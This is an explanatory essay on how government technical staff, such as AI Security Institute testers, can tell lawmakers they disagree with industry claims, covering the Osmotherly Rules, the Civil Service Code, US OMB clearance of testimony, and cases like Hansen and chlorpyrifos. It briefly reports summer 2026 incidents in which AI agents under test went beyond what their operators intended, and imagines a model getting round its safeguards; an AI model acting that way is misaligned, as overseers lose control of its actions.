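# How government technical staff can tell lawmakers that they disagree with industry claims

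## Who the officials are and whom they answer to

Governments employ scientists and engineers to judge companies' products. Drug reviewers read clinical trial results, toxicologists estimate how much of a pesticide a child can safely eat, and since 2023 model testers have probed the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities. These technical staff sometimes conclude that a company's public statement about its product is wrong, incomplete or unproven. Legislators writing a law about that product would want to know this. But the staff work for the executive, the part of the state run by ministers or a president, and most of what they know reaches a legislature through their superiors, if at all.

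On 13 October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the UK House of Commons held a hearing on AI safety. It is a select committee, a group of legislators that examines one department or subject and takes evidence. According to the programme in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), a panel of outside researchers appeared first, followed by senior representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The final panel was Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, and two senior civil servants, including Cat Little, the permanent secretary, or top official, of the Cabinet Office. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that the committee put the first panel's evidence to the companies and asked them how they work with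 AISI.

Suppose one of the companies had assured the committee that its newest model was safe to release, but a tester at AISI had watched the same model get round its safeguards a week earlier. The tester would not have been on the witness list. The House of Commons appoints the committee to examine the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's later report on AI safety. But AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, where the Prime Minister had moved it in July under the reorganisation listed in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The committee could question de Zoete, but whether the answer included the tester's result would depend on de Zoete, on Little and, in the end, on a minister.

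### Three chains of accountability

In a parliamentary system such as the UK's, an official answers to a minister and the minister answers to Parliament. The House of Commons can question ministers and bring down the government by a vote of no confidence. Civil servants who appear before a committee speak for their minister, not for themselves. The permanent secretary is a partial exception because, as "accounting officer", he or she is personally answerable to legislators for how the department spends its money.

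The correspondence of autumn 2026 went through the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask him how confident the government was that AI developers were testing their models robustly before release (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). AISI's testers are probably the people in government best placed to know. Three days later *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to the Commons, reported AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. It also reported an incident in AISI's own testing. AISI had published material on both, but the minister gave Parliament the formal account. When Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote about AI regulation, Narayan (2026) replied from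 the Cabinet Office on 23 September and enclosed an article he had written for the *Times*.

Testers' own words can reach lawmakers the same way. In a letter dated 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) briefed the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on the growing risks from AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked the institute to publish the letter the next afternoon, on the day he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister. Members of Parliament could read the letter because he chose to release it.

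American officials also answer to their superiors, and ultimately to a president whom Congress did not choose and can remove only by impeachment. A drug reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) answers through managers to the agency's commissioner, who answers to the health secretary, who answers to the president. The president can dismiss both the commissioner and the secretary. Congress is outside this chain of command but can influence it in other ways. It votes the agency's money, and the Senate confirms or rejects the president's choice of agency head. Committees can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Presidents sometimes resist these by arguing that internal advice is confidential, and the dispute can outlast the bill that prompted it.

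A president's opponents may hold the majority on a congressional committee, and they then have a strong motive to look for an official who disagrees with the administration. In the Commons, the governing party normally has a majority on committees. Labour, the party in government, holds seven of the eleven seats on the business committee. The committee still criticises the government, and its November report lists ten gaps in the government's framework for AI safety, but the members who would have to press a minister hardest often belong to the minister's own party.

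In the European Union, the equivalent staff work for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them itself. They answer to a commissioner through a director-general, and the commissioners answer collectively to the European Parliament. Parliament can remove the commissioners only as a group, through a motion of censure that needs two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. It is unlikely to do that over one disputed test result, so its members rely on written questions, committee hearings, their share of control over the budget and a yearly vote on whether to approve the Commission's past spending.

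### Regulators, testing institutes and legislative advisers

The effect of an official's disagreement with a company depends on what the official's employer can do about it. A regulator has legal powers. In the US, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and it must submit its trial data to get that approval. If reviewers think the data do not support the company's claim, and their superiors agree, the drug stays off the market whether or not a legislator hears of the disagreement.

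AISI tests AI models but has no power to forbid them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it also has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor any action when the public body and the company disagree about safety. Before the October hearing, the committee had published a list of questions in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). One of the questions was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing.

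Voluntary cooperation achieves a good deal. AISI works with developers to strengthen security before release, and a developer that accepts a finding can fix the fault without any law. When a company does not accept a finding, a drug reviewer can recommend refusal, but a tester at an institute without powers needs someone else to act. That is a minister or, where existing law gives ministers no power over the company, the legislature. Lawmakers therefore matter more to these officials than to most regulators' staff, but the officials have no more direct way to reach them.

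Legislatures also employ their own advisers, such as those at the House of Commons Library and, in the US, the Congressional Research Service. The Library published a briefing by Rough (2026) the day before the October hearing. *AI safety* introduces members to the risks and to the ways governments manage them, and notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. Because Rough works for the House, her briefings reach members without going through a minister. But Library researchers do not test unreleased models or see a company's raw results, so they depend largely on what companies, academics and officials have made public.

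Three of the public bodies that deal with frontier models (those at or near the most capable available) are AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) and the EU AI Office. All three belong to the executive. AISI is a testing institute inside a central government department. CAISI sits in the Department of Commerce, which set it up to test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The EU AI Office is part of the Commission and helps to enforce the AI Act, under which the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. An engineer at the AI Office is therefore in a position closer to a drug reviewer's than to that of a tester in London or Washington.

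### How a dispute with a company becomes a dispute with a superior

An official who thinks a company is wrong may have the agency's full support. The official then speaks for the agency and disagrees only with the company. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to clear the sedative thalidomide because she considered the evidence from its American distributor inadequate. The company complained to her superiors, who backed her. Reports from Europe then linked the drug to severe birth defects.

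Once a minister or agency head has accepted the company's claim, or made a decision that depends on it, staff who repeat their original finding contradict their boss as well as the company. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 2015 to end the use of the insecticide chlorpyrifos on food crops, and in November 2016 its scientists published an assessment that found unsafe exposure through food, above all for young children. Dow AgroSciences, the main manufacturer, disputed the science. In March 2017 a new agency head, Scott Pruitt, rejected the petition for a ban on the ground that the science on harm to the developing brain was unresolved. After that, anyone at the agency who publicly defended the unchanged assessment was also disagreeing with Pruitt.

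This can happen without superiors being corrupt or even wrong, because they have more to weigh than the technical question. When the UK government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, it also announced a new AI taskforce at the centre of government to drive AI strategy and, in the Cabinet Office's words, "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth". The ministers who hear from AISI's testers therefore also have a growth policy to deliver. The US Department of Commerce exists largely to promote American business, and the Commission wants European companies to adopt AI while it polices the companies that build it.

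Testing institutes that rely on a company's goodwill for early access to its models face a subtler pressure. The head of an institute might reasonably fear losing access to the next model if the institute publicly contradicts the company, and might keep a finding private for the sake of safety. The tester who made the finding could think that access doesn't justify withholding it. Both would be arguing about which choice would do less harm, and hardly about the company's interests.

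Whether an official has the agency's backing affects how much weight a lawmaker can give the testimony and what the witness risks by giving it. An official with that backing presents the agency's reasoning, supported by its internal review. An official who was overruled within the agency presents a personal judgement. Colleagues may have examined and rejected that judgement, or a superior may have set it aside for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and an outsider may not be able to tell which happened. Only the overruled official needs protection from the employer.

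### Where a position comes from and whether it is true

An industry claim is a statement by a company or trade body about what its product does, how safe it is, or what a rule would cost. A position is safety-led if its advocates justify it with an estimate of harm, and industry-led if they gain from the product.

A position can be both safety-led and industry-led, because "safety-led" describes the grounds given for it and "industry-led" describes who is speaking. A large developer that asks for compulsory safety tests because it fears an accident holds a position that is both, and it may also expect smaller rivals to struggle with the cost. Neither label shows whether the position is correct. Lawmakers cannot see the developer's motives, but they can check what harm it describes, how likely that harm is, and what evidence supports the claim.

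Companies are often right about their products because they usually hold the best data. Drug makers run most of the trials. AI developers have the training records, the internal models and the logs of what those models did. Even AISI relies on this material. According to ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), the institute's November letter to the Prime Minister drew on the companies' internal data as well as its own tests. The post includes Anthropic's report that AI models lead 26 per cent of the company's research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. An official who refused all company figures would know much less about the risk, but companies can choose which data to show.

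Officials have their own biases, which do not all run in the same direction. Drug reviewers have a standing reason to be too cautious, because a reviewer who clears a harmful drug can expect a public inquiry, while patients who would have benefited from a drug still under review seldom know it and seldom complain. Funding can also encourage caution, because a body that measures a danger tends to grow when ministers take that danger seriously. The UK's 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for a package that included frontier AI testing, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

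Capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it deals with, works in the opposite direction. In her September letter, Onwurah raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. He was to take what she described as a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest. ARIA does not test models for the government, and a conflict of interest does not prove that a decision was biased. Still, people who move between government and industry bring loyalties and career prospects with them, and an institute that relies on companies for access has a reason to avoid antagonizing them.

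Officials can also be mistaken. AISI was among the organisations that reported incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, given a task, went beyond what their operators intended. Narayan told the Commons that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access in its test environment, and that across the incidents the models had lacked sufficiently robust controls. AISI stopped the activity, investigated, published the results and began to tighten its safeguards. It had misjudged the kind of risk that it warns companies about, though this does not discredit its measurements of other organisations' models.

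In the chlorpyrifos dispute, too, both the manufacturer and outside scientists raised objections. In 2016, most members of an outside scientific panel told the agency that it was premature to base the safe limit on a single study of umbilical cord blood. The agency's scientists changed their method before publishing the November assessment. Anyone who dismissed that objection because Dow also doubted the study would have missed a fair scientific point.

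Knowing who is speaking tells a lawmaker where to look for a slant, such as trials missing from a company's file or a worst case inflated by an official, but only evidence can show whether the slant is there. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes the young field of AI verification as checking whether claims about how systems were developed, tested and assessed stand up to scrutiny. A government tester's claims need that check as much as a company's do. In the invented case at the October hearing, the committee would have to ask both sides which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were switched on, and how many attempts it took to get past them.

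## What neutrality rules let officials say

If the business committee had managed to get the AISI tester to testify about the safeguard, the tester, as a civil servant, would have had to follow rules that governments wrote to keep their staff out of politics. Those rules let staff report that a safeguard failed but give them almost no room to recommend a law about it.

### The Osmotherly Rules

The British rules for officials at select committees are nicknamed the Osmotherly Rules, after Edward Osmotherly, the civil servant who drew up the first version in 1980. The current text is the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014). The government's web page for the guidance, *Departmental evidence and response to select committees* (2010), lists no later edition.

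Civil servants give evidence "not in a personal capacity, but as representatives of their Ministers" (paragraph 4), and do so under ministers' directions (paragraph 9). Since Parliament holds the minister responsible, the minister has to control what the department tells Parliament. If an official contradicted the minister, Parliament would have two versions of the government's position and would not be sure whom to hold responsible for either.

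Under paragraph 12, if a committee wants a particular official, the minister will normally agree, but may send someone else or attend in person. The committee can insist, and the House can enforce its order. Even then, under paragraph 13, the official remains subject to the minister's instructions while answering, so a committee that insisted on hearing the tester could still hear only what the minister had authorised.

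Under paragraph 33, officials should keep their answers "as far as possible" to fact and explanation. They may set out what a policy is, why the government chose it and how far it has met its objectives. They should avoid discussing the merits of alternative policies, including their advice to ministers. If members press them, officials should say the question is for the minister.

Other paragraphs favour openness. Officials should not withhold anything the department would have to release under freedom of information law, and they should correct factual errors as soon as possible. If an answer would reveal confidential material, such as a company's results from an unreleased model, the official warns the committee, which can go into closed session or ask for a confidential memorandum. The committee makes the final decision on what to publish, which might well alarm a developer that shares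 its models voluntarily.

Most technical staff are more likely to reach a committee through written evidence than by appearing in person. Edwards (2019) notes in *Select committees*, from experience as an MP, that civil servants draft their department's written evidence and brief the people who appear. A tester's result can therefore reach a committee in a memorandum that doesn't name the tester. But ministers have the opportunity to clear written evidence, and officials must consult them before withholding anything the committee has asked for. If someone removes the result from the draft and the committee doesn't know to ask for it, the committee won't receive it this way.

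Some officials have more freedom. The "senior responsible owners" who run the government's largest projects may tell a committee when a minister's intervention affected cost or timing, and what they advised about it. Officials at non-ministerial departments, such as the Food Standards Agency, account for their own decisions because no minister heads the department. AISI is part of a department headed by a minister, so its testers don't have this independence. A government that wanted the institute's director to answer personally for the accuracy of its findings could copy either arrangement.

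### Parliament's objection

Parliament has never endorsed the Osmotherly Rules. *The accountability of civil servants*, a House of Lords Constitution Committee report from the 2012–13 session, explains that if committees approved the rules, they would also approve limits on whom they may call and what they may ask. In 1990, a Commons committee also saw a tactical reason to leave the rules alone. Officials often ignored the stricter parts, and the committee feared that a rewrite might produce milder rules that the government would fully enforce.

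The chairs of the select committees attacked the rules in November 2012. Sir Alan Beith, who led them, read out their complaint in a Commons debate two months later (Parallel Parliament, 2013). The chairs accepted that officials could refuse to answer for policy. But they held that officials have a duty to Parliament itself to report the facts and explain how their department carried out a policy, and that a truthful answer could never breach ministerial responsibility. Beith told Chambers (2012), in *Select committee chairs reject rules on quizzing civil servants*, that the rules "can be used in an attempt to stifle witnesses".

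UK Parliament's *publication of reports on select committees* records that the chairs wanted government and Parliament to write the guidelines together. In an article for the trade magazine *Civil Service World*, Beith complained that the government was offering only to consult them on its own revision. The government then issued the 2014 edition, which kept the minister's right to choose the witness. *SROs to give evidence at Parliamentary Select Committees under updated Osmotherly Rules* (Owusu Tutu, 2014) quotes Francis Maude, the minister responsible, as saying that the new edition "restates the primacy of the principle of ministerial accountability".

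The practical argument behind that phrase is that ministers need officials to tell them privately when a plan is bad, and officials may stop doing so if a committee can make them repeat it in public. Two former heads of the civil service, Lord Wilson and Lord Turnbull, told the Constitution Committee that confidential advice was part of the relationship between ministers, officials and Parliament, and that removing it would disturb the rest of that relationship. Maude and the two most senior civil servants of the day agreed that advice should stay confidential, but they also favoured releasing more of the evidence behind policies, and test results are one kind of evidence.

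The Lords noted that government scientists were something of a special case because they had on occasion freely disclosed their scientific advice to committees. The 2014 edition contains no exception for them. Under the 2005 edition, which the Lords examined, officials had to avoid discussing the merits of alternative policies only "where this is politically contentious". The government dropped those words in 2014, so a tester who wants to compare two testing regimes can no longer justify doing so on the grounds that the parties don't disagree about them.

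The government and the committee chairs both accepted that an official may report facts. They disagreed about who picks the official and whether a minister may withhold a fact.

Beith's committee, which covered justice, consulted prison and probation officers online because they could not openly express their views. When it tried the same with court staff, the Ministry of Justice was much less cooperative. Online consultation suits a workforce of thousands, but in a small testing team, a detailed account of one experiment would probably identify who wrote it.

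### The Civil Service Code

The Osmotherly Rules rest on the Civil Service Code, which forms part of every civil servant's terms of employment and has had a basis in statute since 2010. Its four values are integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Objectivity means basing advice and decisions on rigorous analysis of the evidence and not ignoring inconvenient facts. Impartiality means acting on the merits of the case and serving governments of different parties equally well. Civil servants must also keep the confidence of current ministers while remaining able to work equally well for future ones.

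The Code forbids civil servants to knowingly mislead Parliament or to disclose official information without authority. If a minister told the tester to say that the safeguard had held, the tester would have to refuse. If the minister told the tester not to discuss the result, the tester could decline to answer, but could not give a misleading answer, even one that was accurate in every detail. For example, "The company gave us full access and we tested the model thoroughly" would be misleading if it left a committee thinking that the tests had gone well.

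A bill before the House of Lords in autumn 2026 would add a duty of candour, which requires people to volunteer the truth as well as not to lie. Andy Burnham, now Prime Minister, introduced an earlier version as a backbencher after the Hillsborough stadium disaster. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), the duty would apply to public inquiries and coroners' investigations, with criminal penalties for breaching it. The notes do not list select committees, though ministers could extend the duty to other kinds of investigation. As the bill stands, a tester would have a legally enforceable duty of candour to an inquiry into an AI disaster, but not to a committee trying to prevent one. Each public body would also have to adopt a code of ethics that expects staff to be candid in their work. The code could help the tester in an argument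 with a superior, but it would not allow them to disclose information without authorisation.

### American and European limits

American law restricts agencies that campaign for bills more than officials who hold opinions on them. Under section 1913 of title 18 of the US Code, which dates from 1919, federal employees may not spend public money on attempts to influence legislation unless Congress has authorised it. They may still respond to a member of Congress who asks, and send Congress requests for legislation through official channels. The Justice Department has read the law as aimed mainly at large publicity campaigns that urge the public to press Congress.

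Congress puts similar limits in its annual spending laws. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken one of them, a ban on lobbying. The agency was defending a new water pollution rule that some members of Congress wanted to block, and its blog post linked to campaign groups' pages that urged readers to contact Congress. The agency disputed the conclusion. The auditors did not object to its scientists' findings on streams and wetlands.

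The Hatch Act of 1939 bars federal employees from using their official authority to affect an election and from political activity on duty, meaning activity for or against a party, a candidate for partisan office or a partisan group. An engineer at CAISI who tells a Senate committee that a model's safeguard failed does neither, even if one party's candidates are campaigning on AI safety that month. The same engineer would break the Act by using an official account to urge a vote for those candidates. Neither law stops a reviewer or tester from answering a senator's question about a product, and the usual obstacle is that the agency has to clear testimony.

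The EU Staff Regulations are closer to the British model. Article 11 requires officials to work objectively, impartially and with loyalty to the Union. Article 17 bars them from disclosing information from their work without authorisation unless it is already public. Article 17a protects their freedom of expression, within the bounds of loyalty and impartiality, but requires them to notify their institution before publishing anything about the Union's work. The institution then has 30 working days to object, and to do so it must show that publication could seriously harm the Union's legitimate interests.

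The notification rule is milder than the earlier rule, which required officials to get permission before publishing. Bernard Connolly, an economist at the Commission, did not get permission for his 1995 book attacking the plan for a single European currency. The Commission dismissed him, and the Court of Justice upheld the dismissal in 2001.

Article 19 covers testimony only in legal proceedings, where an official normally needs permission to reveal information from work. A 1995 decision by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission covers testimony to the Parliament's committees of inquiry. Under that decision, an official's institution chooses whom to send, and the official speaks on its behalf and as it instructs. These rules are almost identical to Osmotherly paragraphs 4 and 12, except that the legislature agreed to them. An engineer at the AI Office must also respect the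 AI Act's protection of trade secrets, which can cover much of what developers hand over.

### Where a finding turns into a view on a bill

The British and European rules, and to a lesser degree American practice, separate fact from policy. An official with authority may report a finding about a product, but views about what the law should be belong to ministers and legislators. This distinction works well in clear-cut cases but less well for the statements a tester would most want to make.

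The statement "this safeguard failed in our tests" can be a fact or an opinion, depending on the standard for failure. If the company claimed that nobody could get past the safeguard and a tester did, the safeguard failed by the company's own standard. If the company claimed only to make misuse harder, one success in a thousand attempts might be consistent with the claim. Calling that result a failure would bring in the tester's opinion of how much risk is acceptable.

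In some fields, the law already defines what counts as safe. US pesticide law requires "reasonable certainty" that residues on food will cause no harm, and toxicologists at the Environmental Protection Agency applied that standard when they judged exposure to chlorpyrifos unsafe. The UK has no equivalent legal standard for frontier AI models, so a tester who calls one "unsafe" has to supply the standard as well as the measurement. It is safer to report how many attempts succeeded, under what conditions, and what the company had claimed.

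The statement "The company's summary omits this result" is easier to check, because anyone with both documents can compare them. But listeners may infer that the company hid the result, when it may have left it out because the result came from an earlier version or arrived after the summary went to press. An official can state the omission and the dates, but saying that the company hid the result is a claim about motive and needs separate evidence.

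The claim that "voluntary testing is not enough" is partly factual, and paragraph 33 lets officials address that part by explaining how far a policy has met its objectives. If the government's stated aim is to test every frontier model before release, an official can report that the institute received nine of the year's fourteen models in time (the figures are invented). Politicians must decide whether nine is enough and whether the benefits of compulsory testing would outweigh its drawbacks. In November, the business committee reached its own conclusion about what voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee. AISI's director could have supplied the figures for that conclusion but could not properly have argued for a law.

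A factual statement can also sound like a comment on policy when it contradicts what a minister's policy assumes. In 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt, an outside scientist who chaired the government's advisory council on drugs. Nutt had ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and had criticised ministers for tightening the law on cannabis. Johnson argued that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Nutt's criticism of the cannabis decision was plainly about policy, while his ranking was a scientific judgement that depended on how he weighed different kinds of harm. But British law is meant to classify illegal drugs by harm, so the ranking alone would have embarrassed the minister.

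### One disagreement in four versions

Suppose a company tells a committee that its new model reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks, but an AISI tester has found that it does not. The tester could express this disagreement in four ways.

| What the tester tells the committee | Does the UK allow it? | The rule that decides |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested the released version with its safeguards on. In 31 of 200 attempts it gave working help with an attack." | Yes | Paragraph 33: fact and explanation |
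| "We sent the company that result three weeks before release. Its published summary leaves it out, and its claim of reliability does not match what we measured." | Yes, if the department has agreed to disclose the exchange | Paragraph 33 on fact; paragraph 34 on what to disclose |
| "A law requiring repairs before release would have kept this version off the market." | Doubtful | Paragraph 33: merits of alternative policies |
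| "Voluntary testing is not enough. I advised the minister to end it, and you should vote for compulsory testing." | No | Paragraphs 5 and 33; impartiality under the Code |

The first version is the least dramatic but very damaging to the company's claim. It is also specific enough for the company to answer. The company could reply that the 200 attempts came from experts with unusual access, or that it repaired the fault the next day. The second version depends on private correspondence, so an official unsure about disclosing it would have to consult the minister.

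The third version is the hardest to classify. It contains no recommendation and might be true, but it compares the present policy with another one and makes the other look better, so a cautious official would refer the question to the minister. A committee member can get most of the same information by asking for a number, which the rules allow officials to give: "How many models did companies release this year with a fault that you had reported and they had not fixed?"

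In the US, an engineer at CAISI could give the fourth version in reply to a senator's question without breaking section 1913. The Hatch Act would not apply because no party or candidate is involved. The engineer's superiors could still object that the agency had not cleared it. At the EU AI Office, an official would need permission to give even the first version if the result was unpublished. The fourth would break the official's duty to speak as the institution instructs.

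### Whether neutrality favours the company

Critics of these rules can point to the October hearing. The companies' representatives could argue for any law that suited them, while the officials who followed could explain the government's policy but not recommend a different one. If a company says that its model is safe and that voluntary testing works, and the official replies only that this is a matter for ministers, members hear one side of a technical dispute, which helps the company.

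The British government made this worse in 2025, at least for a time. White and Thomas, of the Institute for Government, a think tank, reported that the Prime Minister's communications team had banned officials from speaking at events that included audience questions or where journalists were expected. According to Chaytor's *Good policymaking requires open dialogue* (2025), the bodies that expressed concern included the Science Media Centre and the Campaign for Science & Engineering. A minister pointed out that civil servants already had to clear in advance any public material that drew on their official experience (Parallel Parliament, *Civil Servants*, 2025).

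By October 2025 the government had clarified the guidance. *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public* (Markson, 2025) reports that a minister called it important for civil servants to speak in public about their own responsibilities. Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2026) shows that in March 2026 the government was still working on a new version and gave no date for it. The ban concerned public events and did not change the Osmotherly Rules. Still, a tester who cannot explain a published result at a conference has one less way to come to a legislator's notice.

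One argument for neutrality is that officials may have to work for a different government after the next election. If AISI's testers campaigned for compulsory testing, a party that opposed the policy might take office seeing the institute as an opponent, and might ignore its findings or replace its staff. Even before then, a company could answer a bad test result by saying that the testers had wanted compulsory testing all along. Testers also have no better claim than anyone else to decide how much risk a country should accept in return for cheaper or more useful products, because that is not a technical question.

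This is a good reason for officials to keep quiet about bills, but not about test results. A future government has little reason to distrust a tester who reported 31 successes in 200 attempts if the tester would have reported zero just as readily. Officials also do not have to argue for a law themselves. The outside researchers on the first panel in October could argue for any law they liked, but they could not use results that AISI had not published.

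The objection is therefore strongest when a minister withholds a finding, which the Osmotherly Rules make fairly easy. The minister can send a witness who did not run the test, and can decide that the company's confidentiality comes first. A committee that suspects this can write to ask the minister whether the department holds any result that contradicts the company's claim. The minister may refuse to give details. But a minister who knowingly gives a false "no" has misled Parliament and by convention should resign.

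## How testimony is cleared before lawmakers see it

In the US, a government scientist's written testimony normally goes through the White House before it reaches Congress, in a process called "clearance". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, circulates the draft, collects objections and tells the agency when it may send the text. Clearance matters because members of Congress depend on agencies for much of what they know. Richardson (2019), in *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise*, calls information from the executive branch vital to the legislative process.

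Clearance began in 1921 as a way to control spending. The budget office's first director reasoned that most laws cost money and therefore concerned his office, according to the office's own account in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Legislative Policy of the Bureau of the Budget*.

### From the agency's draft to the hearing

The rules are in the September 1979 version of Circular A-19 (OMB, 1979). Administrations of both parties have restated them. Under President Biden, OMB (2021) said the purpose was to keep testimony consistent with the president's "policies and programs". Vought (2025) used the same words under President Trump in *Legislative Coordination and Clearance*.

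The agency that receives the invitation drafts the testimony. It must submit the draft to OMB before sending it outside the executive branch, and should allow at least five full working days. If the committee has asked for answers to particular questions, the agency attaches them. OMB sends the draft to other interested agencies and to White House offices, which can support it, object or propose different wording. OMB may then ask the agency for more information, or call a meeting to settle differences or "clarify the facts". Finally, it gives the agency its "advice" on whether the testimony fits the president's programme.

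Under section 8 of the circular, an agency that receives contrary advice from OMB on a report must reconsider its position but need not change it. If it keeps its position, it includes OMB's advice in full so that Congress sees both. The circular's definition of a report includes testimony. According to Vought's memo, however, OMB "resolves any issues" before it clears testimony and makes sure that the text agrees with administration policy. An agency that depends on OMB for its budget request is unlikely to insist on its rights under section 8.

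The circular also might not cover a hearing purely about science, since it defines a report as a written expression of official views "on a pending bill". But OMB (2019) included written testimony by executive officials in its list of what the circular covers, with no mention of a bill.

The review of testimony by Thomas Karl, a climate scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, is unusually well documented. Karl appeared before the House Oversight Committee in July 2006, and the committee's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science under the Bush Administration* (2007) reproduces the reviewers' edits and comments. His draft described modern climate change as "dominated by human influences". A reviewer at the White House Council on Environmental Quality changed "dominated" to "affected" and commented that there were "views all over the place". The Office of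 Management and Budget deleted a sentence that said there was a more than 95 per cent probability that humans were largely responsible for many recent climate changes. It asked for the source and whether this was Karl's personal opinion or the administration's position, and said it was open to rewording the sentence.

NOAA resisted some changes. It kept a statement that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming since the 1970s, after the council's reviewer said he might drop his objection if he was wrong. Political appointees at NOAA and its parent department, Commerce, also made cuts. At 12.32 on the morning of the hearing, NOAA's head of legislative affairs emailed Karl changes to his spoken statement. One change added a warning that a chart of carbon dioxide and temperature did not establish cause and effect. No such chart can do so on its own, and Karl included the warning when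 he spoke.

### What the witness may still say

Clearance controls prepared testimony more tightly than spoken answers. Under OMB's *Section 36 -- Communications with Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2000), part of the budget instructions known as Circular A-11, witnesses "will give frank and complete answers to all questions" but should avoid "volunteering personal opinions" that conflict with the president's programme or budget request. A scientist who disagrees with a cleared sentence can therefore explain why if a member asks, but should not raise the disagreement unprompted. Written answers to members' post-hearing questions go back through clearance if they express views on legislation, so a member who wants the scientist's own answer should ask at the hearing.

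Circular A-19 also lets agencies skip clearance for a bill that their staff draft at the request of a committee or member, as long as the covering letter states that the draft commits neither the agency nor the administration. The agency must still tell OMB about the request. A toxicologist could help a senator define a safety test this way, although the letter could not recommend the bill.

### Agencies outside the system

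The circular exempts agencies that the law requires to send testimony to Congress without prior clearance, but does not name them. A 1974 law, since extended, exempts the main financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve Board, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Their testimony must state that the views are the agency's own and not necessarily the president's. Other statutes exempt the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board.

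The FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), NASA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have no general exemption from this clearance. CAISI has none either, so its engineers' written testimony would pass through the Commerce Department and OMB. That review matters more since CAISI's reports were halted. An exemption covers the agency as a whole, so a crash investigator's superiors at an exempt agency can still edit the investigator's testimony.

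### Hansen's question

In spring 1989 a Senate committee invited James Hansen, who ran a NASA climate research institute, to explain what scientists could conclude from climate models. His draft testimony predicted that a rapid rise in greenhouse gases would intensify drought across most low and middle latitudes, and that better models were very unlikely to change this conclusion. On Friday 5 May, three days before the hearing, NASA headquarters faxed him OMB's changes.

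*Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger* (Hansen, 2024) gives the wording of OMB's changes to Hansen's testimony. OMB added a paragraph, written as if by Hansen, that described his results as estimates from evolving models "and not as reliable predictions". It also added a sentence calling the relative contributions of nature and human activity to the greenhouse gases' effect "scientifically unknown". Hansen had written that many ways of slowing the growth of carbon dioxide would make economic and environmental sense whether or not the greenhouse effect was a concern. OMB changed this to say that any such policy *should* make sense on those other grounds, which turned his observation into a condition for acting.

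Hansen objected, but OMB gave way only on chlorofluorocarbons, industrial gases that have no natural source. *Political Interference with Government Climate Change Science* (Hansen, 2007) says that NASA told Hansen to accept the changes or not testify. He accepted them, then faxed Senator Al Gore, who was to chair the hearing, to suggest that Gore ask about them. Gore telephoned that evening and asked whether Hansen would talk to the *New York Times*. The newspaper ran the story on its front page the morning of the hearing.

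Gore read out two conflicting passages from Hansen's testimony and asked, "why do you directly contradict yourself" (Hansen, 1989, in *Climate Surprises*). Hansen replied that OMB had added the second passage during its review, and that he disagreed with it. He accepted that the White House could review statements about policy, and objected only to "being forced to alter the science".

The committee had received the cleared text, as OMB required, and Hansen had answered a question frankly. But this method depended on Hansen being willing to risk his position and on a chairman who wanted a fight with the administration. Gore called the changes "science fraud" and promised "the Congressional equivalent of World War III" if anyone retaliated. When Gore spoke of scientists telling Congress the truth, Hansen interrupted to say, "We have to be careful to distinguish between truth and opinion."

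OMB's doubts had some basis. Jerry Mahlman, who ran a NOAA climate laboratory and testified beside Hansen, put the chance of more extensive mid-continental drought at about two in three, while Hansen thought it much more likely. Hansen also told the senators that OMB's sentence about natural and human causes was scientifically correct, though he would not have written it. By 2007 he was calling it misleading. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stop Playing Global-Warming Word Games* seems fair in criticizing Hansen for claiming more certainty than the science warranted and OMB for attributing to him views he did not hold.

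The hearing embarrassed the White House but did not end the practice. In 2007 Hansen told the House Oversight Committee that OMB's editing of scientific testimony now seemed to be accepted.

### Gerberding's missing pages

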